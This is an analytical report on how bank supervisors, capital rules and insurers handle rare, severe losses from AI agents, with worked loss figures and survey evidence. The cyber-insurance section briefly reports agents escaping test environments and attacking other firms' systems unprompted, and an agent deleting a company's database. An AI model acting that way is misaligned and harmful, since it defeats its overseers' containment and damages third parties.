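The argument for counting AI losses under existing risk types is good. If an AI lending tool approves bad loans, the loss is a credit loss, and if an agent pays the wrong person, the loss is operational. A bank that also kept a separate AI total could count the same loss twice, or leave it to an AI committee that has no control over lending. The OCC also writes that the bank should identify, measure, monitor and control AI's contribution to each existing risk. "Measure" is the closest any of this US guidance comes to calling for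 a number, though what measuring involves depends on the bank's own framework.

Banks don't have to track when many of their uses of AI depend on the same model. A bank might use one provider's model to settle disputes, answer customers, check for fraud and summarise loan applications, and list each use in a different department's risk report. In April the agencies asked banks to consider how shared data or assumptions could make several traditional models fail together. The OCC doesn't require banks to assess this combined risk for generative AI and agents, where a shared fault is more likely. Internal reports may list such concentrations, according to Morrison Foerster, but a bank could leave them out.

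### State examiners, Britain, Canada and Singapore

About 79% of US banks answer to a state as well as a federal agency, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The article reports that the states' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September. The group's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, also covers state-licensed financial companies that aren't banks. Since the April guidance is for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, the state playbook may be the most specific advice on AI that applies to many small lenders. Like the OCC's framework, it is a resource for examiners.

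Britain went further, and earlier. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published supervisory statement SS1/23 in 2023. The statement took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use their own models to set their capital. It counts methods with qualitative output as models, so a system that writes text can be covered. Banks should also consider applying the same care to important rule-based software, which the US definition leaves out. The board should decide how much model risk the bank will accept, and a named senior manager is responsible for the bank's whole approach. That only partly meets American Banker's test, which was about each agent.

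Canada's Guideline E-23, from the federal regulator OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks. It explicitly includes AI, and a model's autonomy can raise its risk rating. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that cover generative AI and agents at all financial institutions. Under the proposal, each institution would list its uses of AI and judge how much each one matters based on its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it.

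| Guidance | Date | Generative AI and agents | What makes it stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies, SR 26-2 | In force since April 2026 | Excluded | Materiality |
| OCC examiner framework | November 2026 | Covered | Consequences of failure, autonomy, human oversight |
| US state examiners' playbook | September 2026 | AI in general | Risk tiers |
| UK, SS1/23 | In force since May 2024 | Covered where they meet the definition of a model | Materiality and complexity |
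| Canada, E-23 | In force from May 2027 | AI covered | Risk rating, including autonomy |
| Singapore, proposed guidelines | November 2025 | Covered | Impact, complexity and reliance |

Only the US excludes AI agents from its main guidance, although the OCC's framework brings it closer to Britain, Canada and Singapore. In all four countries, the approach is similar. A bank sorts its systems by how much harm they could do and puts more effort into those that could do the most. Like the US guidance, the British, Canadian and Singaporean documents don't require banks to estimate an expected loss for each system.

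Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, because they fear serious AI-related disruption could come sooner than they had thought. A recovery plan reduces the size of a loss, so it is worth having even if nobody can agree on how likely the loss is.

### Does AI change how much capital a bank must hold?

Unlike some guidance, capital rules set numerical requirements. Banks have to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, or capital, so that losses fall on shareholders before depositors. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, sets a capital standard that includes an amount for operational risk, which is the risk of losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. If an AI agent sent out $50 million in payments by mistake, the bank would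 have an operational loss.

The Basel formula has two parts:

operational-risk capital = business indicator component × internal loss multiplier

The first part, the business indicator component, depends on the bank's size. Supervisors add up several kinds of income and expense, averaged over three years, to get a business indicator. The component is 12% of the first €1 billion of that figure, 15% of the part from €1 billion to €30 billion, and 18% of the rest. A bank with a business indicator of €10 billion has a component of €1.47 billion.

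The second part depends on the bank's past losses:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (LC ÷ component)^0.8)

The loss component (LC) is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational loss over the past ten years. If that average is €98 million, LC is €1.47 billion, the same as the business indicator component, so the internal loss multiplier is 1.

If the bank launches its payments agent, its capital requirement stays at €1.47 billion, because no term in the formula refers to AI and the business indicator excludes the staff costs that the agent saves. If the agent then loses €200 million, the ten-year average rises by €20 million, the loss component rises to €1.77 billion and the multiplier rises to about 1.057. The bank must then hold about €84 million more capital. At a 10% annual cost of capital, that costs €8.4 million a year until the loss drops out of the average. The requirement rises only after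 a severe failure, so it doesn't distinguish a careful bank from one that has been lucky so far.

Many supervisors have removed this charge. The European Union sets the multiplier at 1 for every bank, and Britain will do the same when its version of the rules starts in January 2027. With the multiplier at 1, the €200 million loss could raise the bank's capital requirement only through the business indicator, by at most €10 million for about three years.

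The largest US banks have worked under an older method that goes much further. They use their own models to estimate the operational loss they would exceed in only one year in 1,000, and they must include scenarios for events that haven't happened to them. A loss with a 1% yearly chance, like the retailer's, would count in full at that level, but the Green Book's P90 leaves it out. The method could therefore force a bank to estimate the loss from a runaway agent, if someone at the bank thinks to propose the scenario. But the Basel Committee dropped the method from its standard in 2017 because banks' models were too complex and their results too hard to compare. US regulators proposed new capital rules for the largest banks in March 2026, and the OCC's list shows no final version by early December.

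When supervisors can count a model's errors, they can require a bank to hold more capital without waiting for a disaster. Under market-risk rules dating from 1996, a bank may use its own model to estimate the daily trading loss it should exceed on only 1% of days. In 250 trading days it should see two or three excesses. If it sees five or more, supervisors raise the multiplier on its capital from 3, up to a maximum of 4 at ten excesses. A bad model can thus raise a bank's capital requirement by a third for the same trades, which gives the bank a strong reason to fix the model.

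This works because the model makes a forecast every trading day that turns out right or wrong by the evening. An agent with a 1% yearly chance of a severe failure gives supervisors one observation a year, so they would need 250 years to collect as many observations as the model gives them in 250 trading days.

### Attention to consequences, without a loss figure

Defenders of the supervisors' approach can say that it lets a bank account for a severe failure without estimating its probability, a number that nobody can support. The retailer's 1% has no good source, and a bank that had to supply such a figure would probably choose one that got the project approved. A bank can much more easily establish that an agent can send money out of the bank and can't get it back. If that fact puts the agent in the top tier, and the bank then has a person approve large payments, the bank has paid for a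 safeguard against a possible loss.

Critics can reply that a bank could complete every step, with an inventory, a validation report and a named owner, and never ask whether the agent is worth its risk. Tiers are also a crude way to make banks account for risk. Suppose that validating a top-tier agent costs $300,000 and takes three months, during which the bank forgoes $300,000 of savings. The total cost is $600,000 whether the agent could lose $5 million or $500 million. If either loss has a 1% chance of happening each year, that cost is 12 times the first agent's expected yearly loss but about an eighth of the second's. The cost might lead the bank to drop the safer agent but not the more dangerous one.

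The critics are right about what the documents contain, but the power to refuse a launch or narrow an agent's permissions matters more than a loss figure. The US position on this is weak because the guidance with the strongest language on effective challenge excludes agents, and the framework that covers agents doesn't bind banks. JPMorgan's reviewers had fuller guidance in 2012 and still gave way. Outsiders can't check whether reviewers do better now, because US law keeps examination findings confidential.

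An examiner could usefully ask for the agent's switching value, the yearly chance of a major loss at which the expected loss equals the savings, instead of an estimate of the actual chance. For the payments agent, which saves $1.2 million a year and could lose $50 million, the switching value is 2.4%. The bank's validators would then have to argue that the true chance is well below 2.4%. If they couldn't, limiting the agent's payouts to $5 million in a weekend would raise the switching value to 24%, and it would be far easier to argue that the true chance is below that.

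## What insurance covers and what it charges

An insurer that sells cover for AI failures has to set a price, whereas bank supervisors don't ask for a loss figure. If companies could easily buy such cover, the retailer's finance team could put the premium in the business case as the rough cost of its 1% chance of losing $20 million. But few if any insurers publish their premiums for AI cover, and most of the cover companies have today comes from policies that don't mention AI.

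### Silent coverage

A business usually buys several policies, each for a different kind of loss. General liability insurance pays when the business injures someone, damages their property or commits "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Professional insurance, such as the errors and omissions (E&O) cover that law firms buy, pays when clients lose money because of bad work. Cyber insurance covers hacking and its consequences, and directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays when shareholders or regulators pursue the people who run the company.

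Insurance policies that neither name nor exclude AI losses might still pay for an AI failure. Insurers call this silent coverage. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, advises policyholders that directors and officers (D&O) and cyber policies may cover claims that a company overstated what its AI could do. Cyber or property insurance may also cover the business a company loses when an AI system disrupts its supply chain.

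Suppose the travel company pays $80,000 a year for professional insurance with a $5 million limit, and the policy doesn't mention AI. If the insurer pays after the mass cancellation, the company recovers a sixth of its $30 million loss. If the chance of such a failure is 1% a year, this cover is worth $50,000 a year, and the company has paid nothing extra for it. But an insurer with 1,000 such customers should expect $50 million a year in claims it never allowed for, and its $80 million in total premiums also has to cover ordinary mistakes.

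The buyer can't rely on silent coverage either. Trout and colleagues expect it to lead to legal battles, as it did when insurers and customers spent years in court over whether older policies covered cyber losses. The travel company has to rebook 40,000 people this week but might wait years for its $5 million.

The retailer's position is worse. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) lists ransom payments, lost business, system recovery, investigations and legal costs among the losses that cyber policies cover. The list doesn't include money that the company's own agent paid out. Some cyber and crime policies also cover fraud, but often up to a much lower limit, and an insurer could argue that there was no break-in because the agent had permission to make every payment.

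### What the standard exclusions remove

Insurers have begun to end silent coverage by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many US insurers use. Since January 2026 it has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI. Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, gives Verisk's paraphrase of them.

| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes when generative AI is the cause |
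|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI to include any machine-learning system that can "create content or responses" after training on data. The definition doesn't distinguish a chatbot that drafts text from an agent that moves money. The exclusion applies to injury "arising out of" such a system, and US courts often read "arising out of" broadly.

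These forms would make little difference to the retailer or the travel company, because general liability insurance already doesn't cover most of the losses in either case. It covers harm to other people, so it wouldn't pay for the retailer's own lost money. It is also limited to physical damage, injury and a short list of wrongs such as defamation, so it mostly wouldn't cover claims from travellers who lost money on cancelled trips. Deleted data usually doesn't count as property damage, because the standard policy doesn't treat electronic data as tangible property.

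The exclusions matter much more when AI harms people or reputations. Trout and colleagues mention Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that sued Google. It alleged that Google's AI search feature invented claims that cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. If the retailer's chatbot invented similar claims about a competitor, the retailer's general liability policy might well cover the lawsuit, but not with CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 attached. CG 40 47 would also exclude cover if the chatbot gave a customer dangerous instructions for a heater and the customer's house burned down.

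### Berkley's broader exclusion

The insurer W.R. Berkley goes further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies (which cover people who manage money, such as pensions, for others). According to Carrier Management, the exclusion applies to claims over any use or development of AI, a company's AI policies and procedures, and its failure to notice that someone else's work came from AI.

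This wording would affect the travel company because E&O is the policy most likely to cover its customers' financial losses. It would also affect a consultancy that hands a client a report with invented references, even if a subcontractor used the AI. If the retailer's shareholders sued its directors for letting an agent pay out $20 million, the D&O insurer could refuse to defend the directors.

| Loss | Policy that might pay | Wording that could stop it |
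|---|---|---|
| An agent pays $20 million in refunds that customers aren't owed | Cyber or crime, both doubtful | Any AI exclusion in those policies |
| An agent cancels 40,000 bookings and travellers sue | E&O | Berkley's |
| Shareholders sue directors over either loss | D&O | Berkley's |
| A chatbot defames a competitor | General liability | CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 |
| A chatbot's instructions injure a customer | General liability or products cover | CG 40 47 or CG 35 08 |

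It is unclear how many policies contain any of these exclusions. Trout and colleagues report that Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed their own forms, and that US regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. But approval only allows an insurer to use a form. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions at Verisk, told Carrier Management that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that Verisk expected a quick rollout because of the interest it had received, and Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* says insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" exclusions.

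Competition may slow the spread of AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Carrier Management that aggressive exclusions could make policies less attractive now that nearly every business uses AI, and that some insurers may charge extra for the risk instead. An insurer that charges extra to remove an exclusion in effect puts a price on AI failure.

Exclusions can also weaken a business case after a company has approved it. Commercial policies usually last a year. If the travel company's E&O insurer adds Berkley's wording at renewal, the company loses cover worth $50,000 a year even though its agent hasn't changed. The manager who runs the agent may never hear about it, because someone else buys the insurance.

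### Cyber insurers respond to agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped controlled test environments and attacked other companies' systems without direct human instruction. Rooprai and Saini wrote in August that nobody had reported damage from these incidents, but that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies. One question was whether an autonomous AI system fits the usual definition of an attacker, because a policy that covers attacks by a "person" might not cover an attack that nobody ordered.

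In September Beazley launched a "clarifying endorsement", an amendment attached to a policy, which it says will give clients peace of mind about AI-related cyber attacks (Insurance Age, *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement*, 2026). The head of cyber insurance at HSB, another insurer, made a similar case in October, arguing for keeping AI-powered attacks within ordinary cyber cover (Snape, *You can't really separate them*, 2026).

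This helps a company worried about criminals with better tools, but does little for one worried about its own agent. The PocketOS agent used a valid token, so a cyber policy's payout in a similar case would depend on whether the policy also covers accidents caused by the company's own systems. Trout and colleagues argue that agent risk differs in kind from cyber risk, because outsiders can redirect an agent with ordinary language and an update can change the behaviour of every copy at once.

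### Policies that name AI losses

Some insurers sell cover that names AI. Rooprai and Saini list Armilla AI, AXA XL and Munich Re's aiSure product, and describe cover for hallucinations, intellectual property infringement and models that underperform. Trout and colleagues also list AIUC and Coalition, which adds AI wording to its cyber policies.

These products take two main forms. An endorsement adds AI cover to an existing policy, often with a lower limit than the rest of the policy. A standalone policy covers AI failures directly, and Trout and colleagues put the current maximum at $50 million, which is more than either the retailer or the travel company could lose in one event. Trout and colleagues also call the products expensive, hard to obtain and often narrow, even though the group includes people at AIUC, QBE and the insurance broker Aon.

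Insurance against underperformance is closer to a warranty than to disaster insurance. It pays if a product misses a promised standard, which helps with project failure and routine error. A company worried about severe failures needs cover for the harm the system causes, and three common conditions could reduce what such a policy pays.

The first concerns the model underneath the agent. To avoid paying many customers for one fault, insurers can exclude losses that come from the model provider, such as hallucinations, outages or defects. Trout and colleagues call this the most workable approach today. But suppose the travel company's agent misread one customer's message and cancelled everything with the same code. The model made the mistake, but the company had let the agent cancel in bulk. If the policy excludes model failures, the company and the insurer would argue over which cause counts,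 and they might never settle it without detailed logs of what the agent did.

The payout also depends on how the policy counts losses. Under a policy with a $10,000 deductible per loss and a $50 million limit, the insurer would pay $29.99 million if the mass cancellation counted as one loss. If it counted as 40,000 losses of about $750 each, every loss would fall below the deductible and the insurer would pay nothing. Policies have clauses for combining related losses, but Trout and colleagues note that the usual tests, such as whether events happened close together in time and place, work poorly for digital failures. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two World Trade Center towers counted as one event or two.

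Protection also depends on who buys the policy. Trout and colleagues report that demand is concentrated among technology providers, investor-backed firms, and finance, legal and medical businesses. Even if a check shows that the travel company's vendor has $50 million of cover, the travel company could recover at most $0.4 million from the vendor, because liability insurance pays what the vendor owes and the contract caps that amount. To recover more, the travel company would have to negotiate a higher cap or buy its own policy.

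### How a quote could replace a guess

The lack of public prices is unfortunate, because a quote would be useful even to a company that didn't buy the policy. The travel company's agent brings in $1.0 million a year after routine errors. If an insurer offered to cover the whole $30 million loss for less than that a year, the agent would still be worth having after paying for the insurance, and the company wouldn't need to settle whether the yearly chance of the loss is 1% or 2%.

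A quote also suggests an upper limit on the insurer's estimate of the chance of a loss. An insurer that asks $600,000 a year to cover a $30 million loss presumably thinks the chance is below 2% a year, since at 2% the expected claims alone would use up the premium. The insurer may be wrong, and insurers competing for business sometimes charge too little. But the insurer loses money if its estimate is too low, unlike the vendor or the project's sponsor.

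The closest thing to a public price is a survey of what buyers said they would pay. The Geneva Association (2025), a research body funded by insurers, commissioned a survey of 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions at companies in six countries. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% wanted insurance designed for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it.

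The 10% may not buy much coverage, despite the apparent demand. On the travel company's $80,000 premium, it is $8,000 a year. With a $5 million limit, that would cover the expected claims only if the chance of a full loss were below 0.16%, about one-sixth of the 1% in the example. Some respondents would pay more, but people may also agree to a price in a survey that they wouldn't pay in practice. If insurers think the risk is anywhere near 1%, many buyers will probably find the quotes too high.

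Insurers can also reward safeguards with lower premiums. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and that insurers of nuclear plants have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' findings. An AI insurer could do the same for a fixed daily limit on refunds, which would save the retailer money each year. Some evidence suggests that insurance reduces losses in this way. In a German survey they cite, cyber losses at insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But careful firms may simply be more likely to buy insurance, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers improve security.

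### Is agent risk unpriced?

Trout and colleagues mainly argue that agent risk is largely unpriced and that insurers can't see how much of it they hold. Their strongest figure is Aon's estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in silent coverage as of March 2026. In September, *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026) attributed a very similar finding to an industry report. It may be the same figure, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

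Aon earns money by arranging insurance, so it gains if companies and insurers conclude that existing policies are inadequate, as does AIUC, the AI insurer that employs Trout. The estimate may still be right, and its direction is plausible given how few policies mention AI. But outsiders can't check the size of the exposure because insurers don't measure it.

"Unpriced" is also a little strong, because premiums already include whatever AI losses have reached insurers so far. An insurer sets an E&O premium from the customer's business, size and past claims, so if AI mistakes lead to more claims, premiums will rise for everyone. But insurers don't charge separately based on whether a customer runs an agent with access to payments. Since few such losses have become public, a surcharge of nearly zero might have been right up to now, but it could become too low if it stays there while companies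 give agents more access.

Trout and colleagues also cite a survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, in which nearly half of the underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. They contrast this with the one in five businesses that reported having a mature way to govern autonomous agents, and conclude that many underwriters are misjudging the risk.

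The contrast is weaker than it looks. Cueto's *Underwriters weigh AI loss scenarios in new study* reports that the survey had 144 responses in mid-2025, when far fewer companies had deployed agents. It asked about AI risk in general, and a firm can manage a chatbot adequately without a mature system for governing agents. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers also try to choose careful customers, but doubt that this explains the whole gap. More than half of the underwriters did not say that customers were managing the risk adequately.

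The Lloyd's Market Association calls the exercise an opinion survey, and ran it because the market lacked underwriting and claims data on AI. That lack of data may be better evidence for the argument than the survey answers are. The underwriters do seem to worry about the right kind of loss for companies that deploy AI. In the Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026), the scenario with the highest potential impact was in professional indemnity, the British name for E&O, where AI gives clients bad advice or service and they lose money. Berkley's exclusion applies there too.

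### Why limits stay low

Trout and colleagues' third piece of evidence is about accumulation risk. They cite a figure from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI account for more than 80% of deployments, measured by business use of models through APIs. An insurer would need to know the three providers' share among its own customers, and how many of those customers also depend on the same cloud company or payment tool. Trout and colleagues say nobody tracks this systematically.

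Losses can arrive together even when companies use different models. A single court ruling could make thousands of companies liable for something their agents have done for years, and every insurer would face the claims at the same time. Technical safeguards and backup models wouldn't protect against this. Trout and colleagues note that the US liability insurance market nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because of unexpected changes in legal doctrine.

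Insurers therefore keep limits low. An insurer with 100 AI policies of $50 million each could lose $5 billion if one event hit them all. The global cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to a Munich Re estimate in Rooprai and Saini's report. A large bank or airline might want far more than $50 million of cover. Trout and colleagues think limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, but only if insurers share data on incidents, agree on common policy wording and model disasters together. They expect that governments will have to take on most of the risk for catastrophes beyond the low tens of billions of dollars.

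A buyer that includes insurance in a business case lasting several years also faces the risk that cover may be available only until the first big loss. After 2001, insurers withdrew from terrorism risk so abruptly that major construction projects stopped until governments intervened, and Trout and colleagues warn that something similar could happen after an AI disaster. The travel company's premium could triple, or no insurer might renew its policy, because of a failure at a company it had never heard of.

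### A simulated insurance market

If the risk of severe failures keeps companies from using AI, insurance should lead more of them to use it. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* by simulating 300 invented firms in 11 industries. Over 300 days, the firms could sign contracts with four AI vendors and, in one version of the market, buy insurance from four private insurers. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, made each firm's decisions based on its finances, its past losses and its neighbours' behaviour.

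The losses came from 68,058 office tasks, such as cleaning up files, updating records and drafting emails, that an AI agent carried out in an isolated environment. A program checked each result for errors and broken rules, and fixed formulas turned these into dollar losses. Yuan and colleagues ran the market three times with insurance and three times without, keeping everything else the same.

| Average at the end of the simulation | Without insurance | With insurance |
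|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75.0% | 84.4% |
| Bankrupt firms, out of 300 | 4.33 | 1.33 |
| Index of total capital | 101.85 | 103.86 |

The insurers collected $7.8 million in premiums and paid $4.7 million in claims, so firms as a group paid more than they got back. Insurance still kept some of them in business, because the money arrived just after a large loss, when they were most likely to run out of cash.

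The result is plausible, but it is weak evidence about real companies. The bankruptcy figures come from 13 failed firms without insurance and four with it, across all three runs. The increase in AI use ranged from 6 to 13 percentage points between runs. The program's design also makes insured firms react less to losses, which explains part of the result. Each firm has a running memory of its losses, which uninsured losses strengthen and insurance payments weaken, and the language model reads that memory before deciding whether to keep using AI.

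The simulated insurers also faced easier conditions than real ones. Yuan and colleagues held constant two problems that trouble most insurance markets: customers who take less care once they have cover, and risky customers who are more eager to buy it. About 97% of the simulated firms that used AI ended up insured, unlike in the real market, where insurers are still writing exclusions. Losses arose task by task at individual firms, so the simulation can't show whether insurers would survive a fault that hit most of their customers at once.

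Yuan and colleagues also cite better evidence from outside AI, a field experiment in Ghana in which farmers with insurance against poor rainfall invested more in risky production. It is reasonable to expect some companies to do the same. But this insurance pays according to measured rain, which neither side can easily dispute, while the travel company might have to prove whether its own settings or the vendor's model cancelled the bookings.

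## Why severe failures may be left out, and when that is reasonable

A company's business case for an AI agent may include no figure for a severe failure because the company never thought of the loss, or because it considered the loss, set a daily limit and saw no point in guessing a probability. Readers can't tell which from the document alone, since the usual templates have no row for such a loss and few companies are known to have had one.

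### Losses that nobody in the company has seen

People tend to give rare events too little weight when they know them only from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), tested this on 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half read a description of each gamble, including the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, each linked to a hidden gamble, and could press them as often as they liked before choosing one to play for real money. Each student made three such choices, out of six in the study.

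The problem closest to the retailer's offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, with each point worth two cents. Taking the certain loss is like paying for a safeguard that removes a larger risk, and it was slightly better than the gamble, which lost 3.2 points on average. Of the students who knew the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had only pressed the buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

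The button-pressers mostly hadn't pressed enough times to get a reliable sense of the odds. They stopped after a median of 15 presses, and 12 of the 25 who faced the loss problem saw the large loss less often than its odds implied. All 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. The retailer's manager has even less evidence. Running the refund agent for two years is like pressing the button twice with a 1% chance of disaster each time, so 98% of managers in that position will have seen no disaster.

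Hertwig and colleagues studied students playing for cents, who are very different from an investment committee, and counted anything with a probability of 20% or less as rare. But later research has found the same effect, at a smaller size. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig's *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found an average gap of about 10 points on one measure and 13 on another. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, and it grew as the event became rarer. When both options were risky, the gap nearly vanished on the first measure and shrank on the second.

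A manager deciding whether to pay for a limit on the refunds an AI agent can issue is choosing between a small certain cost and a rare loss, and the gap is large for choices of that kind. But a manager choosing between an agent and a team of clerks faces some risk either way. The experiments therefore give more reason to expect companies to leave out safeguards than to expect them to launch agents they should not have launched.

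Writing the odds of a severe failure into the business case might help, but it could also make a committee too cautious, because the students who read the odds seemed to give rare events too much weight. The effect of a written figure may also wear off. In related experiments, people who chose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a one-in-20 chance of losing 20 preferred the sure loss at first but switched to the gamble within about five rounds.

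Comparing an agent's limits at launch and at renewal would show whether companies behave in the same way. It is sensible to loosen the limits after new tests of the safeguards, but a year without incidents is not enough reason on its own, because it provides almost no information about a 1% event.

IT budgets provide a much larger record of companies misjudging rare, expensive outcomes. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) argues that overruns follow a power law, in which very large values are far more common than a bell curve implies, and that managers severely underestimate the large ones. Two of these researchers had earlier analysed 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%, but one project in six overran by 200% on average. If both figures are simple averages, the other five-sixths came in about 8% under budget,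 so a manager who had seen only a few projects could easily conclude that IT budgets were reliable. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compared IT with 22 other types of project and found its cost risk uniquely high.

This evidence is about cost forecasts, not the harm a system does once it is running. Even if the retailer's agent cost three times its $800,000 budget, the extra $1.6 million would be less than a tenth of the holiday-weekend loss, and the retailer would see the overrun coming in its monthly accounts. The evidence does show that companies can fail to account for rare, extreme outcomes even when they have plenty of data, which makes it plausible that they also do so when they have none.

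### Bonuses arrive before losses

A manager can know the odds of a severe failure and still prefer to leave the loss out. Suppose the travel company's head of customer service gets a $50,000 bonus when the booking agent goes live, and would lose $400,000 in future pay if the mass cancellation happened in the first year. Launching is worthwhile for the manager if the yearly chance of a mass cancellation is below 12.5%, but for the company only if it is below 3.3%. Between those two figures, the manager gains from a launch that the company should refuse.

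Chief executives have a similar problem with timing. Their median tenure is about five years (Apotheker, 2026, *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain*). If the chance of disaster were 1% a year, about 95% of them would finish five years without one. *The CEO Agenda 2026* (Oliver Wyman Forum, 2026) reports that chief executives spend half their time planning for less than a year ahead, and that 11% of companies replaced their chief executive in 2025.

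The best-known survey on this is *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), by the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG). It covered 2,360 executives, 640 of them chief executives. Half of the chief executives thought their job stability depended on getting AI right. According to Apotheker, a BCG partner, more than half of the other respondents thought the chief executive or the board should resign if the company lost market share because of a weak AI strategy. The published slides include no similar question about losses caused by the company's own AI.

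These answers show that chief executives feel exposed, but not that they feel more exposed to moving slowly than to moving carelessly, since a $30 million failure would presumably also count as getting AI wrong. BCG also found, perhaps more usefully, that the share of executives confident that AI will pay off falls from 62% among chief executives to 48% among non-technical executives below the top tier. BCG suggests that chief executives may have a blind spot about the work involved or, more charitably, that people near the top of a company feel better about any change they are leading.

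Ignorance and incentives call for different remedies, and a company could easily find out which is causing it to leave out severe failures. It could add an estimate to the business case, such as a 1% chance each year of a $30 million loss, along with the price of a limit on the AI agent that would prevent most of that loss. A sponsor who had not thought of the risk would probably accept the limit, while one whose bonus depends on the launch date would be more likely to argue that 1% is too high or ask to postpone the limit until a later version. Identifying the cause by comparing companies would be harder. Britain makes banks hold back part of senior managers' bonuses for years, so if incentives are the cause, its banks should limit their agents more tightly than other firms do. But banks also have supervisors, who could produce the same result.

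### When somebody else bears the loss

A company may leave out part of a loss because it would never pay that part. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed parties that could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 who faces a possible liability of $100,000 will treat it as a liability of $30,000, because they have nothing more to lose.

In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and ℓ is the loss. The best outcome for everyone together is the level of care that minimises

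x + p(x) × ℓ

A company whose assets, y, are smaller than ℓ can never pay more than y. If it must pay for any harm it causes, and it cares only about its average result, it minimises

x + p(x) × y

Suppose the travel company has assets of only $5 million. Its expected cost from the mass cancellation is then $50,000 a year instead of $300,000, and travellers would bear most of the rest. If the $90,000 human review of group bookings catches 90% of severe failures, it would prevent $270,000 of expected loss a year, but only $45,000 of that would be the company's. Skipping the review is therefore rational from the company's point of view.

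If the company is liable no matter how careful it was, the review is worth paying for once the company has $10 million in assets. If it is liable only when careless, and the review counts as enough care, the threshold falls to $9 million, because paying for the review removes the liability altogether. Shavell proves more generally that a negligence rule gives companies with limited assets a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does.

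Such a company also has less reason to insure. A policy covering the full $30 million would cost at least $300,000 a year, and five-sixths of that would go toward losses its customers would otherwise bear. In Shavell's model, a company that is indifferent to risk never buys this insurance, and one that dislikes risk buys none unless its assets reach a certain level.

This is a theory about incentives, with no data on AI, and it fits small firms best. A retailer with $2 billion in assets can pay for a weekend failure that costs it $20 million, and will bear the whole loss. But large companies can also avoid costs that fall on outsiders who never claim compensation. When PocketOS lost its database, people who turned up for rental cars lost part of their Saturday, and probably none of them sought compensation from PocketOS. Tomei and colleagues similarly point out that the expected value in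 an ordinary investment appraisal covers the firm's private returns and leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately adds it.

If companies leave out severe failures because they have too few assets to pay for them, poorly capitalised firms should set looser limits on their agents and buy less insurance than rich firms whose agents have the same access. If people are overlooking rare events, assets should make little difference. Requiring companies to hold more assets or buy insurance would help only in the first case. Even then, Shavell warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that such rules may keep some small firms out of worthwhile activities, and that compulsory insurance can weaken the incentive to take care when insurers can't observe how careful their customers are.

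### Rivals are deploying too

Boards seem to be pressing for speed. TechIntelPro's *BCG Survey Reveals AI Implementation Gap Between CEOs and Boards* (2026) reports that 61% of chief executives said their boards were pushing AI faster than they thought prudent. Board members who were less confident in their own knowledge of AI were more likely to think their company was too slow, and BCG suggests fear of missing out as one cause. However, chief executives may be inclined to present themselves as more prudent than their boards.

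The earlier BCG survey asked chief executives which of several statements best described their feelings about investing in AI. In every region, more chose confidence that AI would pay off than pressure to act or risk falling behind. The share choosing pressure was 26% in Britain, 23% in the United States and 3% in India.

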